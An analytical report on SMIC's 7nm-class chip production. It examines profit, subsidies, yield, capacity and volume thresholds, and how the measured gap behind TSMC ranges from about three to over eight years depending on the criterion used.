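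Some of SMIC's profit came from investments. According to its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026), profit attributable to shareholders rose 111 percent in the first half, but only 63 percent without one-off items. The largest of these was a $219 million gain on investments held by associated companies. In the third quarter, SMIC's share of its associated companies' results turned into a loss, so net profit fell 11 percent from the previous quarter, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026).

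Operating profit is a better guide because it leaves out these investments. It roughly doubled from a year earlier to $710 million in the third quarter, so SMIC's main business did improve. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 21 percent in 2025 to 29.9 percent in that quarter. SMIC expected a margin of 26 to 28 percent for the fourth quarter.

The improvement came partly from fuller factories. SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter. 凤凰网 calculated that depreciation and amortisation, mainly the gradual writing-off of buildings and machines, made up about 42 percent of SMIC's cost of sales. SMIC bears this cost whether or not the machines are busy, so each additional wafer lowers the average cost per wafer. SMIC had also raised prices for products in short supply.

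Much of the new demand was for older technology. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the increase to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips for AI systems. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing research institute, told Global Times that such supporting chips mostly use 28nm and older processes. SMIC's revenue from smartphone chips fell by about 10 percent year on year, to roughly $440 million, so Huawei's phone processors are unlikely to have driven the increase. SMIC has no separate category for AI accelerators, so its figures don't rule out a contribution from Ascend chips.

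SMIC's average wafer price shows how much of its business is in cheaper products. In the first half of 2026 it was $966 per 8-inch equivalent. SMIC counts a 12-inch (300 mm) wafer as 2.25 of these, so the average was about $2,170 per 12-inch wafer, less than a sixth of the $14,500 assumed above for a 7nm-class wafer.

SMIC used to publish more detail. DIGITIMES notes that SMIC stopped reporting revenue from its FinFET processes, which include 14nm and everything more advanced, in the second quarter of 2020. It dropped the breakdown by node altogether in the first quarter of 2022. Shilov's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* describes how the company combined 14nm revenue with 28nm in between. The 2025 accounts treat the whole company as one segment. The research projects listed in the 2026 interim report are all for 28nm or older processes, even though phones with N+3 chips had been on sale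 for months.

SMIC reports that no customer, counted together with its subsidiaries, accounted for 10 percent or more of its 2025 revenue, so Huawei's direct purchases were less than $933 million. At the example's price of $14,500 a wafer, that would buy at most about 5,400 wafers a month. Huawei may have bought more through separate companies, or paid much less per wafer.

The accounts give more detail on subsidies, though again only for the company as a whole. The $473 million in government funding equalled 44 percent of SMIC's profit before tax in 2025. Without it, SMIC would still have made about $600 million before tax, so it does not depend on direct subsidies to avoid a loss.

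The state can also help by providing capital and accepting a low return. SMIC co-owns several factories with outside investors, which have included state funds. In 2025, its five main part-owned subsidiaries made a combined profit of $377 million on net assets of $27.5 billion, a return of 1.4 percent. New factories not yet fully running probably lowered the return, but few commercial investors would accept it for long.

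One of the five subsidiaries is SMSC, which runs the Shanghai factory where SMIC introduced its 14nm process and is widely thought to make its 7nm-class chips. SMIC publishes only combined results for the five. It owned at least 40 percent of each, yet its share of their combined profit was only 20 percent. This can happen only if some of them lost money and SMIC held larger stakes in the loss-makers than in the profitable ones.

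Of the five companies, SMIC held its smallest stake, 40.06 percent, in SMSC, which suggests that SMSC was profitable. If SMSC had made no profit, the profitable companies among the other four would have to have earned about $1 billion or more, while the rest lost at least $620 million. That seems unlikely, since the whole SMIC group earned just under $1 billion after tax. The calculation assumes the owners divided profits according to their year-end stakes. SMSC's profit would also include any subsidies and its income from 14nm chips, so it is only weak evidence that the 7nm-class processes pay for themselves.

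## Volume: what "at scale" means

A foundry could make chips at a good yield and an acceptable cost but still supply very few. Under the volume criterion, a node counts as achieved only once monthly output passes a specified quantity, though people often don't say what that quantity is.

The best-known example is Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's remark of 19 September 2023 about 7nm production "at scale", made three weeks after Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale. The Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023) took this to mean a scale that would let China keep up with the United States. A Reuters report, published in The Jakarta Post as *No evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes* (2023), took it to mean making such phones in large volume. Sales of a few million phones would refute the remark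 as Reuters read it, but not as the Examiner did.

The remark was also about evidence, and three weeks after the launch, outsiders had little way of knowing how many chips SMIC could make. Raimondo could therefore have been right even if SMIC was already making them in quantity. Testing the claim against later evidence requires a threshold for "at scale", such as a fixed number of chips, a share of TSMC's output on a comparable process, or enough chips to meet demand in China.

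### A fixed number of chips

The industry roadmap's threshold of 10,000 units a month is very low for a phone chip, and SMIC almost certainly passed it with the Kirin 9000S. Huawei's October 2026 announcement of more than 100 million products with Kirin chips allows a much stricter test. *从回归到持续迭代* (王, 2026) dates the start of the count to Kirin's return on 29 August 2023. Reaching 100 million products in the following 37.5 months requires an average of about 2.7 million a month.

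Some of these products may not contain a 7nm-class chip. 凤凰网's *麒麟归来三年，华为终端发货破亿* (2026) lists the Mate, Pura, nova and Enjoy lines, and Huawei did not break down the total by process. At least one of the cheap Enjoy phones, the Enjoy 70, uses the Kirin 710A, an older chip that SMIC makes at 14nm. The total may also include a few products with leftover chips made by TSMC, such as the Qingyun laptop.

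These exceptions would have to be very large to matter for a low threshold. If only a quarter of the products had a 7nm-class chip from SMIC, the average would still be about 670,000 a month, or 67 times the roadmap's figure. If "at scale" means hundreds of thousands of phone chips a month, SMIC has reached it. But a three-year average doesn't show how quickly output grew, so it can't establish when SMIC reached that level or prove that Raimondo was wrong in 2023.

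### How volume can hide low yield

A foundry with a low yield can still deliver many chips by starting more wafers. The table shows how many wafers SMIC would need to make 2.7 million phone chips a month, assuming each is 140 mm², the size of the Kirin 9030. The first yield in the table corresponds to a defect density (D0) of 0.14 per cm², the level that several reports about SMIC imply.

| Yield | Good chips per wafer | Wafers needed per month |
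|---|---|---|
| 82% | 369 | 7,200 |
| 50% | 225 | 11,900 |
| 20% | 90 | 29,700 |
| 10% | 45 | 59,400 |

The number of phones available to Huawei's customers would be the same in every row, but SMIC would pay for up to eight times as many wafers, which would leave it less capacity for other chips.

The total puts a rough lower limit on the yield, because SMIC has a limited number of machines. At a 10 percent yield, the phone chips alone would need more wafers than the highest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2025. This is stronger evidence against the 10 percent claim than the sale of one phone was, although it is weaker if many of the products contain 14nm chips or smaller dies.

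The choice of product also matters, because a foundry can pass a threshold set in units by making small chips. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect density that gives a 70 percent yield on Kirin chips, a line would produce about 30 times as many Kirin chips as 800 mm² AI dies. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone processors made better business sense.

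### A share of TSMC's output

TSMC began volume production of 7nm chips in April 2018. TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) reports that the company made its billionth good 7nm die in July 2020, an average of about 37 million a month. Huawei's monthly average, over a longer period, is about 7 percent of that.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to SMIC. TSMC counted dies for more than 100 products from dozens of customers, while Huawei's total leaves out its AI chips and everything SMIC makes for other companies. But the AI chips would add little, because even 1.5 million Ascend chips a year, with two dies each, would need 250,000 good dies a month.

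Wafer starts are a better measure of volume because they depend less on die size. In 2018 TSMC planned to have capacity for 1.1 million 10nm and 7nm wafers a year by the end of 2019, or about 92,000 a month, according to Cadence, a chip-design software company. By September 2020 its 7nm output had reached 130,000 wafers a month and was heading for 140,000, according to Chen in *TSMC 7nm process output to top 140,000 wafers monthly*.

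Estimates for SMIC differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of the year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But Nikkei Asia's sources said China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to the full text in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) dates the Nikkei report to 25 February 2026.

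| Estimate or target | Wafers per month | Share of TSMC's planned 7nm output for late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| China, early 2026 (Nikkei Asia) | Under 20,000 | Under 14% |
| SMIC, end of 2025 (Patel and colleagues) | 45,000 | 32% |
| SMIC, 2026 (Patel and colleagues) | 60,000 | 43% |
| SMIC, 2027 (Patel and colleagues) | 80,000 | 57% |
| China's target for 2027 or early 2028 | 100,000 | 71% |

If "at scale" means a tenth of TSMC's 7nm output, SMIC has probably reached it. If it means half, SMIC would reach that level in 2027 at the earliest. There is no obvious reason to prefer one fraction over the other.

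SMIC's output also looks closer to TSMC's when measured in wafers than in working chips. At the yields estimated earlier for a 665 mm² AI die (40 percent for SMIC and 55 percent for TSMC's early N7), SMIC would get about 23 percent as many good dies as TSMC from 32 percent as many wafers.

SMIC's share is much smaller when the comparison includes newer processes. SEMI (2025), the chip equipment industry's association, put world capacity at 7nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected 1.4 million in 2028. A capacity of 45,000 wafers a month is about 5 percent of the 2024 total, and China's target of 100,000 would be about 7 percent of the 2028 total. This comparison is closer to the Washington Examiner's reading of "at scale", which China is far from meeting.

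### Which estimate of SMIC's capacity fits its products

Huawei's known products provide a rough check on the two estimates. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which 430,000 are 910Cs and the rest are versions of the 950. The next table is based on three assumptions: SMIC makes every die, one package in five fails, and Huawei ships phone chips at its three-year average rate.

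| Product | Wafers per month at a D0 of 0.14 | Wafers per month at a D0 of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin chips, 2.7 million a month | 7,200 | 8,300 |
| Ascend chips, 1.5 million a year | 5,500 | 9,700 |
| Total | 12,700 | 18,000 |

Making all of Huawei's chips would take fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. The actual number could be lower, since some 910Cs may use dies from TSMC, or higher, since the newest Kirin has two dies and phone shipments may now be above their average. Either way, Huawei's products don't require SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month.

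SMIC's other customers for these processes include the AI chip designer Cambricon. If Nikkei Asia's figure is right, these companies share a few thousand wafers, which would explain why they complain of a shortage. If Patel and colleagues are right, SMIC has tens of thousands of wafers a month that are hard to trace to any product.

Different definitions may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Patel and colleagues estimated capacity at the end of a year, while Nikkei Asia described output. Output trails capacity while a foundry is expanding, because a wafer takes months to process and a new line does not run at full speed immediately.

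The targets are even less certain. One person described to Nikkei Asia a plan to add a further 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats the figures as monthly wafer starts and 500,000 as the total for 2030. An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that very rapid expansion would be hard under the current equipment restrictions. Reaching 100,000 on time would be a large jump from a starting point of under 20,000, but a much more ordinary expansion from 60,000.

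### Enough for demand in China

SMIC falls short of this threshold. Nikkei Asia's sources doubted that Chinese chipmakers could meet all local demand for advanced logic chips even if they increased output drastically. Central and local governments help decide how much capacity each chip designer gets. Huawei comes first, then Cambricon. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than Chinese design skills are.

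But this threshold depends heavily on factors unrelated to the process. Bernstein, cited by KrASIA, estimated that Nvidia had 66 percent of China's AI chip market in 2024 and Huawei 23 percent. If Washington allows Nvidia to sell more chips in China, SMIC has less demand to meet and could move closer to the threshold without changing its output. Tighter limits could move it further away.

Phone chips raise a similar problem. Patel and colleagues point out that the Chinese phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi can still have processors made by TSMC. Whether SMIC should have to replace those chips to meet "home demand" depends on whether the term means everything Chinese companies use or only what they can't buy abroad. A shortage is also poor evidence that a process is immature, because demand can exceed what even an excellent foundry can make.

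### Why finished AI chips are a poor measure

People often judge SMIC by Huawei's Ascend output because AI accelerators attract the most attention. Ascend chips also need memory, and a shortage of it can limit production even when SMIC has spare logic dies. Most versions use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic die.

According to Patel and colleagues, China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out around the end of 2025. They thought CXMT, China's main memory maker, would supply only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that Huawei could make more than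 5 million 910Cs if it had unlimited memory.

So the same supply of logic dies could become 300,000 finished chips or 5 million. Someone who counted only finished chips would see production fall in 2026 and might conclude that SMIC's process had got worse, even though its capacity was growing.

Huawei found a partial way around the limit. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is far above the earlier forecast. Half of them are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower, more plentiful memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The increase therefore came partly from a change in memory and does not directly measure progress in SMIC's logic process.

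The memory argument seems to conflict with reports that SMIC's capacity is the bottleneck, but different companies may face different limits. Huawei gets priority for SMIC's wafers, so it could run out of memory first, while smaller designers are still waiting for wafers. Epoch AI notes that SMIC's output could become Huawei's constraint if Huawei pairs less memory with each unit of computing power, because it would then need more logic dies.

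Patel and colleagues may also overstate how easily SMIC can supply the dies. They write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies a month. That many wafers hold only about 1.6 million 665 mm² dies, and at a 40 percent yield about 640,000 of them would work. "Millions" would be right for a year's production, which is still more dies than Huawei has the memory supply to use.

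### The dispute over 200,000 chips

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him more fully, as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". Kessler also warned against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly.

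Patel and colleagues called the official figure significantly wrong and forecast shipments of 805,000. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei produced about 800,000. If Kessler meant finished chips from all sources, the official figure was probably too low by a factor of four.

Kessler may have meant only the chips that China could make with its own logic dies, which would exclude Huawei's large stock of Ascend dies from TSMC. On that reading, 200,000 two-die chips would need 400,000 good dies from SMIC, or only about 1,000 wafers a month at a 40 percent yield. That is plausible, since SMIC was giving most of its advanced capacity to phones, but this reading is a guess because Kessler's published remarks don't include a method.

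Such estimates can affect policy. In a December 2025 letter to Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a report that estimates of Huawei's production capacity had factored into the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. An estimate that leaves out stockpiled dies could be useful for judging SMIC but understate how many AI chips Chinese companies can buy.

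### Hua Hong as a second manufacturer

The industry roadmap's definition of production also requires a second manufacturer to follow the first, and China may soon have one. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Huali, part of China's second-largest chipmaking group, Hua Hong, was preparing a 7nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. According to Dawn's version of the report, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. The AI chip designer Biren was using the line to make a prototype.

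That capacity would easily pass a low fixed threshold. With 3,000 wafers a month and SMIC's estimated defect density, Huali could make about 1.1 million phone chips or 96,000 large AI dies. But Reuters could not determine how efficient the process was, and Fab 6 was then making 22nm and 28nm chips. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (Chen, 2026) reports that Hua Hong's listed chipmaking company completed its purchase of 97.5 percent of Huali the next month, but the purchase is not evidence that the line works.

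Even if Huali meets its plan, it will be about three years behind SMIC's first 7nm-class phone chip, while the roadmap's original rule allowed three months. Huali's line is also doubtful as independent confirmation. Three of Reuters' sources described Huawei as a partner in the work, and heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* considers it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process. If Huawei helped transfer that process to Hua Hong, the second line would be more like another SMIC factory than an independent producer.

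A successful copy would still show that the process does not depend on one site or one team of engineers. SMIC is attempting a similar transfer from Shanghai to its plants in Beijing. A successful copy would not show that the process is economical, since Nikkei Asia's sources say central and local governments had pressed the leading chipmakers to expand. heise suggests Hua Hong may concentrate on AI accelerators, for which cost matters less than for phone processors.

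## How the year gap changes with the criterion

Measuring how far SMIC trails TSMC takes a date for each company. The year gap is the difference between them:

year gap = date SMIC met a criterion at a given level − date TSMC met the same criterion at that level

The level can be a node or, more precisely, a transistor density. A comparison is like for like only if it uses the same criterion and the same level for both sides.

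Measuring TSMC and SMIC by different criteria can make the gap look too small. TSMC had made a billion 7nm dies by mid-2020, and MinerVa dates production of its SMIC-made mining chip to July 2021. Comparing these dates puts SMIC only a year behind, but it sets SMIC's first small product against a process that TSMC was already running at high volume.

Comparing TSMC's first product with a Chinese volume milestone makes the gap too long. The first phone with a 7nm TSMC chip went on sale in September 2018, and Huawei announced its 100 millionth product with a Kirin chip in October 2026. Those events are eight years apart, but SMIC's delay in shipping a 7nm chip was three to five years.

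Mixing the start of volume production with the first sale causes a smaller error. Phones with chips from a new TSMC process have followed the start of volume production by roughly three to seven months. At 7nm, the gap to Huawei's first phone with an SMIC 7nm-class chip is 5.4 years when measured from the start of TSMC's volume production, but 4.9 years when measured from the first phone with a TSMC 7nm chip.

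### When TSMC reached each level

TSMC began volume production of N7 in April 2018, according to its 2020 annual report, and of N7+ in the second quarter of 2019, according to TSMC (2019). Its *Letter to Shareholders* says N5 followed in the second quarter of 2020 and N6 at the end of that year.

Product announcements give the dates of the first phones with 7nm and 5nm chips. Apple's *iPhone Xs and iPhone Xs Max bring the best and biggest displays* (2018) describes the A12 as the first 7nm chip in a smartphone. Apple (2020) describes the A14 in the iPhone 12 as the first 5nm chip in a smartphone. The iPhone 12 reached shops on 23 October 2020, according to AnandTech's *The Apple 2020 Fall iPhone Event Live Blog* (2020).

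The earliest known N7+ phones are Huawei's. TechInsights' *Introducing the Kirin 990 5G* reports that the Mate 30 5G models began shipping in China on 1 November 2019. The vivo S9 was an early N6 phone, and perhaps the first. In *Vivo S9 5G world’s first Dimensity 1100 smartphone*, Guerrero (2021) expected it in shops on 12 March.

| TSMC process | Volume production began | Earliest known phone on sale | Density (MTr/mm²) |
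|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | April 2018 | September 2018 | About 91 |
| N7+ | Second quarter of 2019 | November 2019 | About 105 to 110 |
| N5 | Second quarter of 2020 | October 2020 | About 138 |
| N6 | End of 2020 | March 2021 | 107.7 |

The densities for N7 and N7+ are estimates. TSMC says N6 is 18 percent denser than N7, so the 107.7 that Ahmad and Wagner measured for N6 implies about 91 for N7 (107.7/1.18). TSMC also says N7+ is 15 to 20 percent denser than N7, which gives 105 to 110.

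N6 came after N5, although N6 is much less dense. TSMC designed N6 so that customers could easily move their N7 designs to it, and N7+ had already reached about the same density more than a year earlier. N6's launch is therefore a poor date from which to count the year gap, though N6 is a good process to compare with SMIC's N+3 under a microscope.

### First shipment at 7nm

SMIC's N+2 process fits about 93 million transistors per mm², close to TSMC's N7. The first phone with an N7 chip, the iPhone XS, went on sale on 21 September 2018. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, the first with an N+2 chip, followed on 29 August 2023, 4.9 years later.

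The mining chip gives a shorter gap, though how much shorter is uncertain. TSMC began volume production of N7 in April 2018, about three and a quarter years before MinerVa's date of July 2021. But MinerVa gave no quantity, and TSMC had already been making N7 chips in risk production before April 2018. TSMC moved N6 from risk to volume production in roughly nine months. If N7 took about as long, the gap between first production runs is closer to four years.

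Counting from first sales avoids this problem, but the date of the first Chinese sale is uncertain. According to SemiAnalysis, MinerVa added the product to its website on 22 September 2021, three years and a day after the iPhone XS reached shops. The listing does not prove that MinerVa had sold any by then. Outsiders had a chip by July 2022, and counting to that date makes the gap 3.8 years. If anyone sold another N7 product before the iPhone, either figure would be slightly higher.

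The phone comparison is better matched, because both chips are large and have to do many different jobs. But the miner is the better guide to when SMIC could first make any working 7nm-class product.

### Why N+3 gives more than one answer

N+3 has no exact counterpart at TSMC, because its density of 113.4 MTr/mm² is slightly above N7+'s and well below N5's. The first phones to use it, Huawei's Mate 80 series, came out in late November 2025. Chen (2025), in *Kirin 9030*, relayed a 25 November report that the chip had appeared in benchmark results for an upcoming model.

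The next table sets a minimum density and finds the first phone from each side that met it.

| Minimum density (MTr/mm²) | TSMC's first phone chip | SMIC's first phone chip | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | September 2018 (N7) | August 2023 (N+2) | 4.9 |
| 100 | November 2019 (N7+) | November 2025 (N+3) | 6.1 |
| 112 | October 2020 (N5) | November 2025 (N+3) | 5.1 |
| 135 | October 2020 (N5) | None by December 2026 | At least 6.1 |

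Raising the minimum density from 100 to 112 shortens the gap by a year, although SMIC's chip is the same in both rows. TSMC sold no chips with a density between those of N7+ and N5, so any minimum just above N7+ moves TSMC's date to October 2020. The N7+ density estimate is also uncertain enough that it could affect the gap.

A reasonable estimate of the gap for N+3 is therefore five to six years. It is six if N+3 is treated as roughly equal to N7+, and five if TSMC's process must be at least as dense as N+3. Counting from the first N6 phone would give 4.7 years, but that ignores the two earlier TSMC processes that had reached or passed N6's density.

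People who call N+3 a 5nm process also get a gap of 5.1 years, by comparing it directly with N5. But SMIC has not reached N5's density, so the last row of the table applies if density is the criterion.

### Yield and lower-bound gaps

If a follower has not yet met a criterion, there is no second date to subtract from. The gap then has a minimum:

lower-bound gap = today's date − date TSMC met the criterion

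Yield at 7nm is the clearest example. TSMC's defect density for N7 had fallen to 0.09 per cm² by about January 2019, three quarters after volume production began. If SMIC has still not come close to that figure, the gap is at least 7.9 years in December 2026 and will be at least 8.9 years in December 2027.

If the yield criterion is loosened to accept a defect density of about 0.14, SMIC had met it by February 2025, when a report of a nearly 40 percent yield on Huawei's Ascend chips implied that density. TSMC must have met the same looser standard by January 2019, and perhaps by April 2018, when its volume production began. The gap is then 6.1 to 6.8 years and no longer growing. It falls to about five years if the figure of 0.14 that SemiAnalysis heard from Chinese sources in September 2023 was right.

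Other estimates make the looser reading harder to accept. LaPedus cites Krish Sankar of TD Cowen, who put the yield of SMIC's 7nm process at 60 to 70 percent in mid-2025, up from under 40 percent at launch in late 2023. Sankar was discussing Huawei's phone shipments, so the figures probably describe phone chips. For a 107 mm² die, the 2025 yields imply a defect density of 0.33 to 0.48 per cm², about four to five times TSMC's early figure. LaPedus also cites the consultant Sam Wang, who estimated that Huawei's 7nm-class chips could reach yields of only 25 to 46 percent, depending on the chip.

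These reports conflict, because a process with Sankar's defect density could hardly make Ascend dies. On current evidence, it seems more likely that SMIC has not matched TSMC's yield, but a defect density of 0.14 is quite possible.

A lower-bound gap also depends on how recent the evidence is. The latest of these yield reports is from mid-2025 and by itself supports a minimum gap of only about 6.4 years. The 7.9-year figure holds only if SMIC has not caught up since then without anyone reporting it. Morgan Stanley's 2026 forecast that yields would reach only about 50 percent by 2030 makes that plausible but does not confirm it.

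### Volume and cost

If the criterion is volume production, the gap depends mostly on how much output counts as volume. The industry roadmap uses 10,000 chips a month. By that threshold, a process reaches volume production at nearly the same time as its first shipment, and the gap is three to five years.

If the criterion is 20,000 wafers a month, the gap is about seven years. TSMC told shareholders that it had ramped 7nm "to high volume" in 2018, and it almost certainly passed 20,000 wafers a month that year, when it was supplying chips for the iPhone. Sankar estimated SMIC's 7nm capacity at around 20,000 wafers a month in mid-2025, of which Huawei had bought about 15,000. These dates give a gap of 6.5 to 7.2 years. The gap would be shorter if SemiAnalysis' higher capacity estimates are right and SMIC passed the threshold earlier.

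Comparing total output gives a similar gap. If TSMC's 7nm output grew linearly from zero in April 2018, its cumulative output rose with the square of time. It reached a billion dies after about 27 months, so it would have reached 100 million after 27 × √0.1, or about eight and a half months, around the end of 2018. Huawei reached 100 million Kirin products almost eight years later, and some of those contain older chips. Counting SMIC's 7nm-class output for other products would shorten the gap somewhat.

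The measured gap can be smaller at a stricter threshold if SMIC has not yet met it. TSMC reached 130,000 7nm wafers a month by September 2020, and SMIC is nowhere near that volume, so the gap is at least 6.2 years and still growing. This is less than the gap of about seven years at 20,000 wafers a month, a volume SMIC has already reached, because TSMC took longer to reach 130,000. SMIC may therefore be further behind at the higher volume, even though the gap measured so far is smaller.

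The gap on cost also depends on who the buyer is. TSMC was selling N7 chips at a commercial price by September 2018. If Huawei is the buyer, SMIC may have met the criterion with its first phone chip in August 2023, or by February 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the Ascend line was profitable. That makes the gap about five to seven years, if neither product depended on subsidies. If the buyers are companies that could choose TSMC instead, SMIC has not met the criterion and the gap is at least 8.2 years.

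### The gaps side by side

A company achieves economical high-volume production on the date it first meets the yield, cost and volume requirements together. TSMC did so for N7 in about January 2019. SMIC has no such date as long as it fails any of the three.

The lower bounds in the table run to December 2026 and rest on the assumption that SMIC has not matched TSMC's yields or costs on either process. The N+3 column gives the gap from both N7+ and N5. TSMC reported in October 2019 that N7+ yields were similar to those of N7, and N5's defect density had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.11 by August 2020.

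| Criterion | Gap at 7nm, in years | Gap at N+3's level, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment, any product | 3.0 to 3.8 | 5.1 to 6.1 |
| Shipment, phone | 4.9 | 5.1 to 6.1 |
| Volume, 10,000 chips a month | About 3 to 5 | About 5 to 6 |
| Volume, 20,000 wafers a month | 6.5 to 7.2 | Not known |
| Yield, D0 of about 0.14 | 6.1 to 6.8 | Not known |
| Yield, close to TSMC's | At least 7.9 | At least 6.3 to 7.2 |
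| Cost, with Huawei as the buyer | About 5 to 7 | Not known |
| Cost, with buyers free to choose TSMC | At least 8.2 | At least 6.1 to 7.1 |
| Economical high-volume production | At least 7.9 | At least 6.1 to 7.1 |

At 7nm, the gap ranges from three years to more than eight depending on the criterion, mostly because SMIC's dates are spread out. TSMC went from volume production to a mature yield in nine months, so its dates are close together, except for the very highest volumes. SMIC met the first criterion in 2021 and has still not met them all.

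The lower bounds are smaller for N+3 than for 7nm because TSMC reached N+3's level later and less time has passed since then. This does not mean that SMIC is closer to making N+3 economically.

### How the criterion changes the trend

The criterion also affects whether SMIC seems to be catching up. Measured by the first phones to use each process, the gap was 4.9 years for N+2 in 2023 and 5.1 or 6.1 years for N+3 in 2025, so it either held roughly steady or grew by about a year.

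The gap in economical 7nm production grew faster over the same period. It was at least 4.7 years when the Mate 60 Pro went on sale and at least 6.9 years when N+3 appeared. One could say that SMIC is roughly keeping pace in product launches but falling further behind every month in yield.

The gap is fixed once SMIC meets the criterion, but until then it is only a lower bound, which grows by a year each year. SMIC's yield could have improved greatly since 2023 and the lower bound would have grown just as quickly. This growth shows only that SMIC has not yet met the criterion, not whether it is getting closer.

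Some analysts count generations instead of years. In 2022, the South China Morning Post put SMIC one to two generations behind TSMC and Samsung. In 2025, LaPedus put it at least two to three generations behind, because SMIC was still selling 7nm-class chips while its rivals were preparing 2nm ones. This method measures the distance to the leaders' newest process, so the gap grows whenever TSMC launches a generation, even if SMIC has made good progress.

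The gap has recently narrowed when measured by finished phone chips. Bernstein's estimate of Huawei's lag behind Apple fell from four years to three with the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro, although SMIC's most advanced process apparently had not changed. Tingbo He, quoted by IT之家, said stacking added as much density as Huawei had gained from three years of shrinking transistors.

The same teardown can support opposite conclusions about SMIC's progress. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, presented N+3 as a significant advancement for Chinese chipmaking. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* ridiculed that description, arguing that SMIC had gone from four years behind in 2023 to six. N+3 is about 22 percent denser than N+2, which is a real advance for SMIC, but TSMC raised density by about 50 percent between the first phones with its N7 chips and the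 first with its N5 chips, in slightly less time than SMIC took.

### Published estimates under a common criterion

Several well-known estimates of the gap disagree partly because they use different criteria. The table shows them recalculated using the first sale of a phone with a chip of similar density, and then using a yield close to TSMC's as of December 2026.

| Estimate | Published gap | First phone at similar density | Yield close to TSMC's |
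|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia, 2024 | 3 years | 4.9 | At least 7.9 |
| Tom's Hardware, from 2018 to 2023 | 5 years | 4.9 | At least 7.9 |
| TechInsights, for 2023 | 4 years | 4.9 | At least 7.9 |
| TechInsights, for 2026 | 6 years | 5.1 to 6.1 | At least 6.3 to 7.2 |
| Bernstein, 2026 | 3 years | 5.1 to 6.1 | At least 6.3 to 7.2 |

Under the phone criterion, the estimates range from 4.9 to 6.1 years instead of three to six. Much of the remaining spread comes from looking at two different SMIC processes, so little of the disagreement is about the dates themselves. The recomputed figures do not replace the originals, because Nikkei Asia and Bernstein wanted to compare finished chips.

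Nikkei Asia's three-year gap is between an N+2 chip and an N5 chip, neither of which was the first made on its process. The first phones with each process were 2.9 years apart, so this choice of chips barely changes the gap. The larger problem is that the comparison treats the two processes as equivalent, although N+2 is about a third less dense than N5.

The two chips were still similar in area, possibly because Huawei fitted less into the newer one. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei's last flagship phone chip from TSMC had three AI cores, while its N+2 chips had two, probably to save space. Chips of similar area can therefore come from processes a generation apart.

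The Tom's Hardware figure hardly changes because it already uses nearly the same criterion on both sides. It would fall to between 3.0 and 3.8 years if SMIC's first product were the mining chip.

TechInsights does not explain how it got four and six years. Counting both of SMIC's processes from the first N7+ phone gives 3.8 and 6.1 years, which round to the same numbers, though this may be a coincidence. If TechInsights did count that way, its figure for 2023 was too low, because N+2 is less dense than N7+. The gap would then have grown by less than the two years its figures imply.

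### Time behind and time to catch up

A gap of six years means that TSMC was at SMIC's present level six years ago. If SMIC advanced at TSMC's historical pace, it would reach TSMC's present level in six years, but it would still be behind because TSMC would have advanced further by then.

The time needed depends on SMIC's speed relative to TSMC's. Suppose SMIC covers s years of TSMC's past progress in each calendar year. The gap then shrinks by s − 1 years annually:

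years to catch up = current gap / (s − 1)

If SMIC is six years behind TSMC, it would catch up in six years by advancing twice as fast, or in twelve by advancing one and a half times as fast. It would never catch up if it advanced no faster than TSMC.

s can be roughly estimated from SMIC's two phone processes. With N+2, SMIC reached the level TSMC had reached in September 2018. About 2.2 years later, with N+3, it reached TSMC's level of either November 2019 or October 2020. SMIC therefore covered 1.1 or 2.1 years of TSMC's progress in 2.2 years, so s was between about 0.5 and 0.9.

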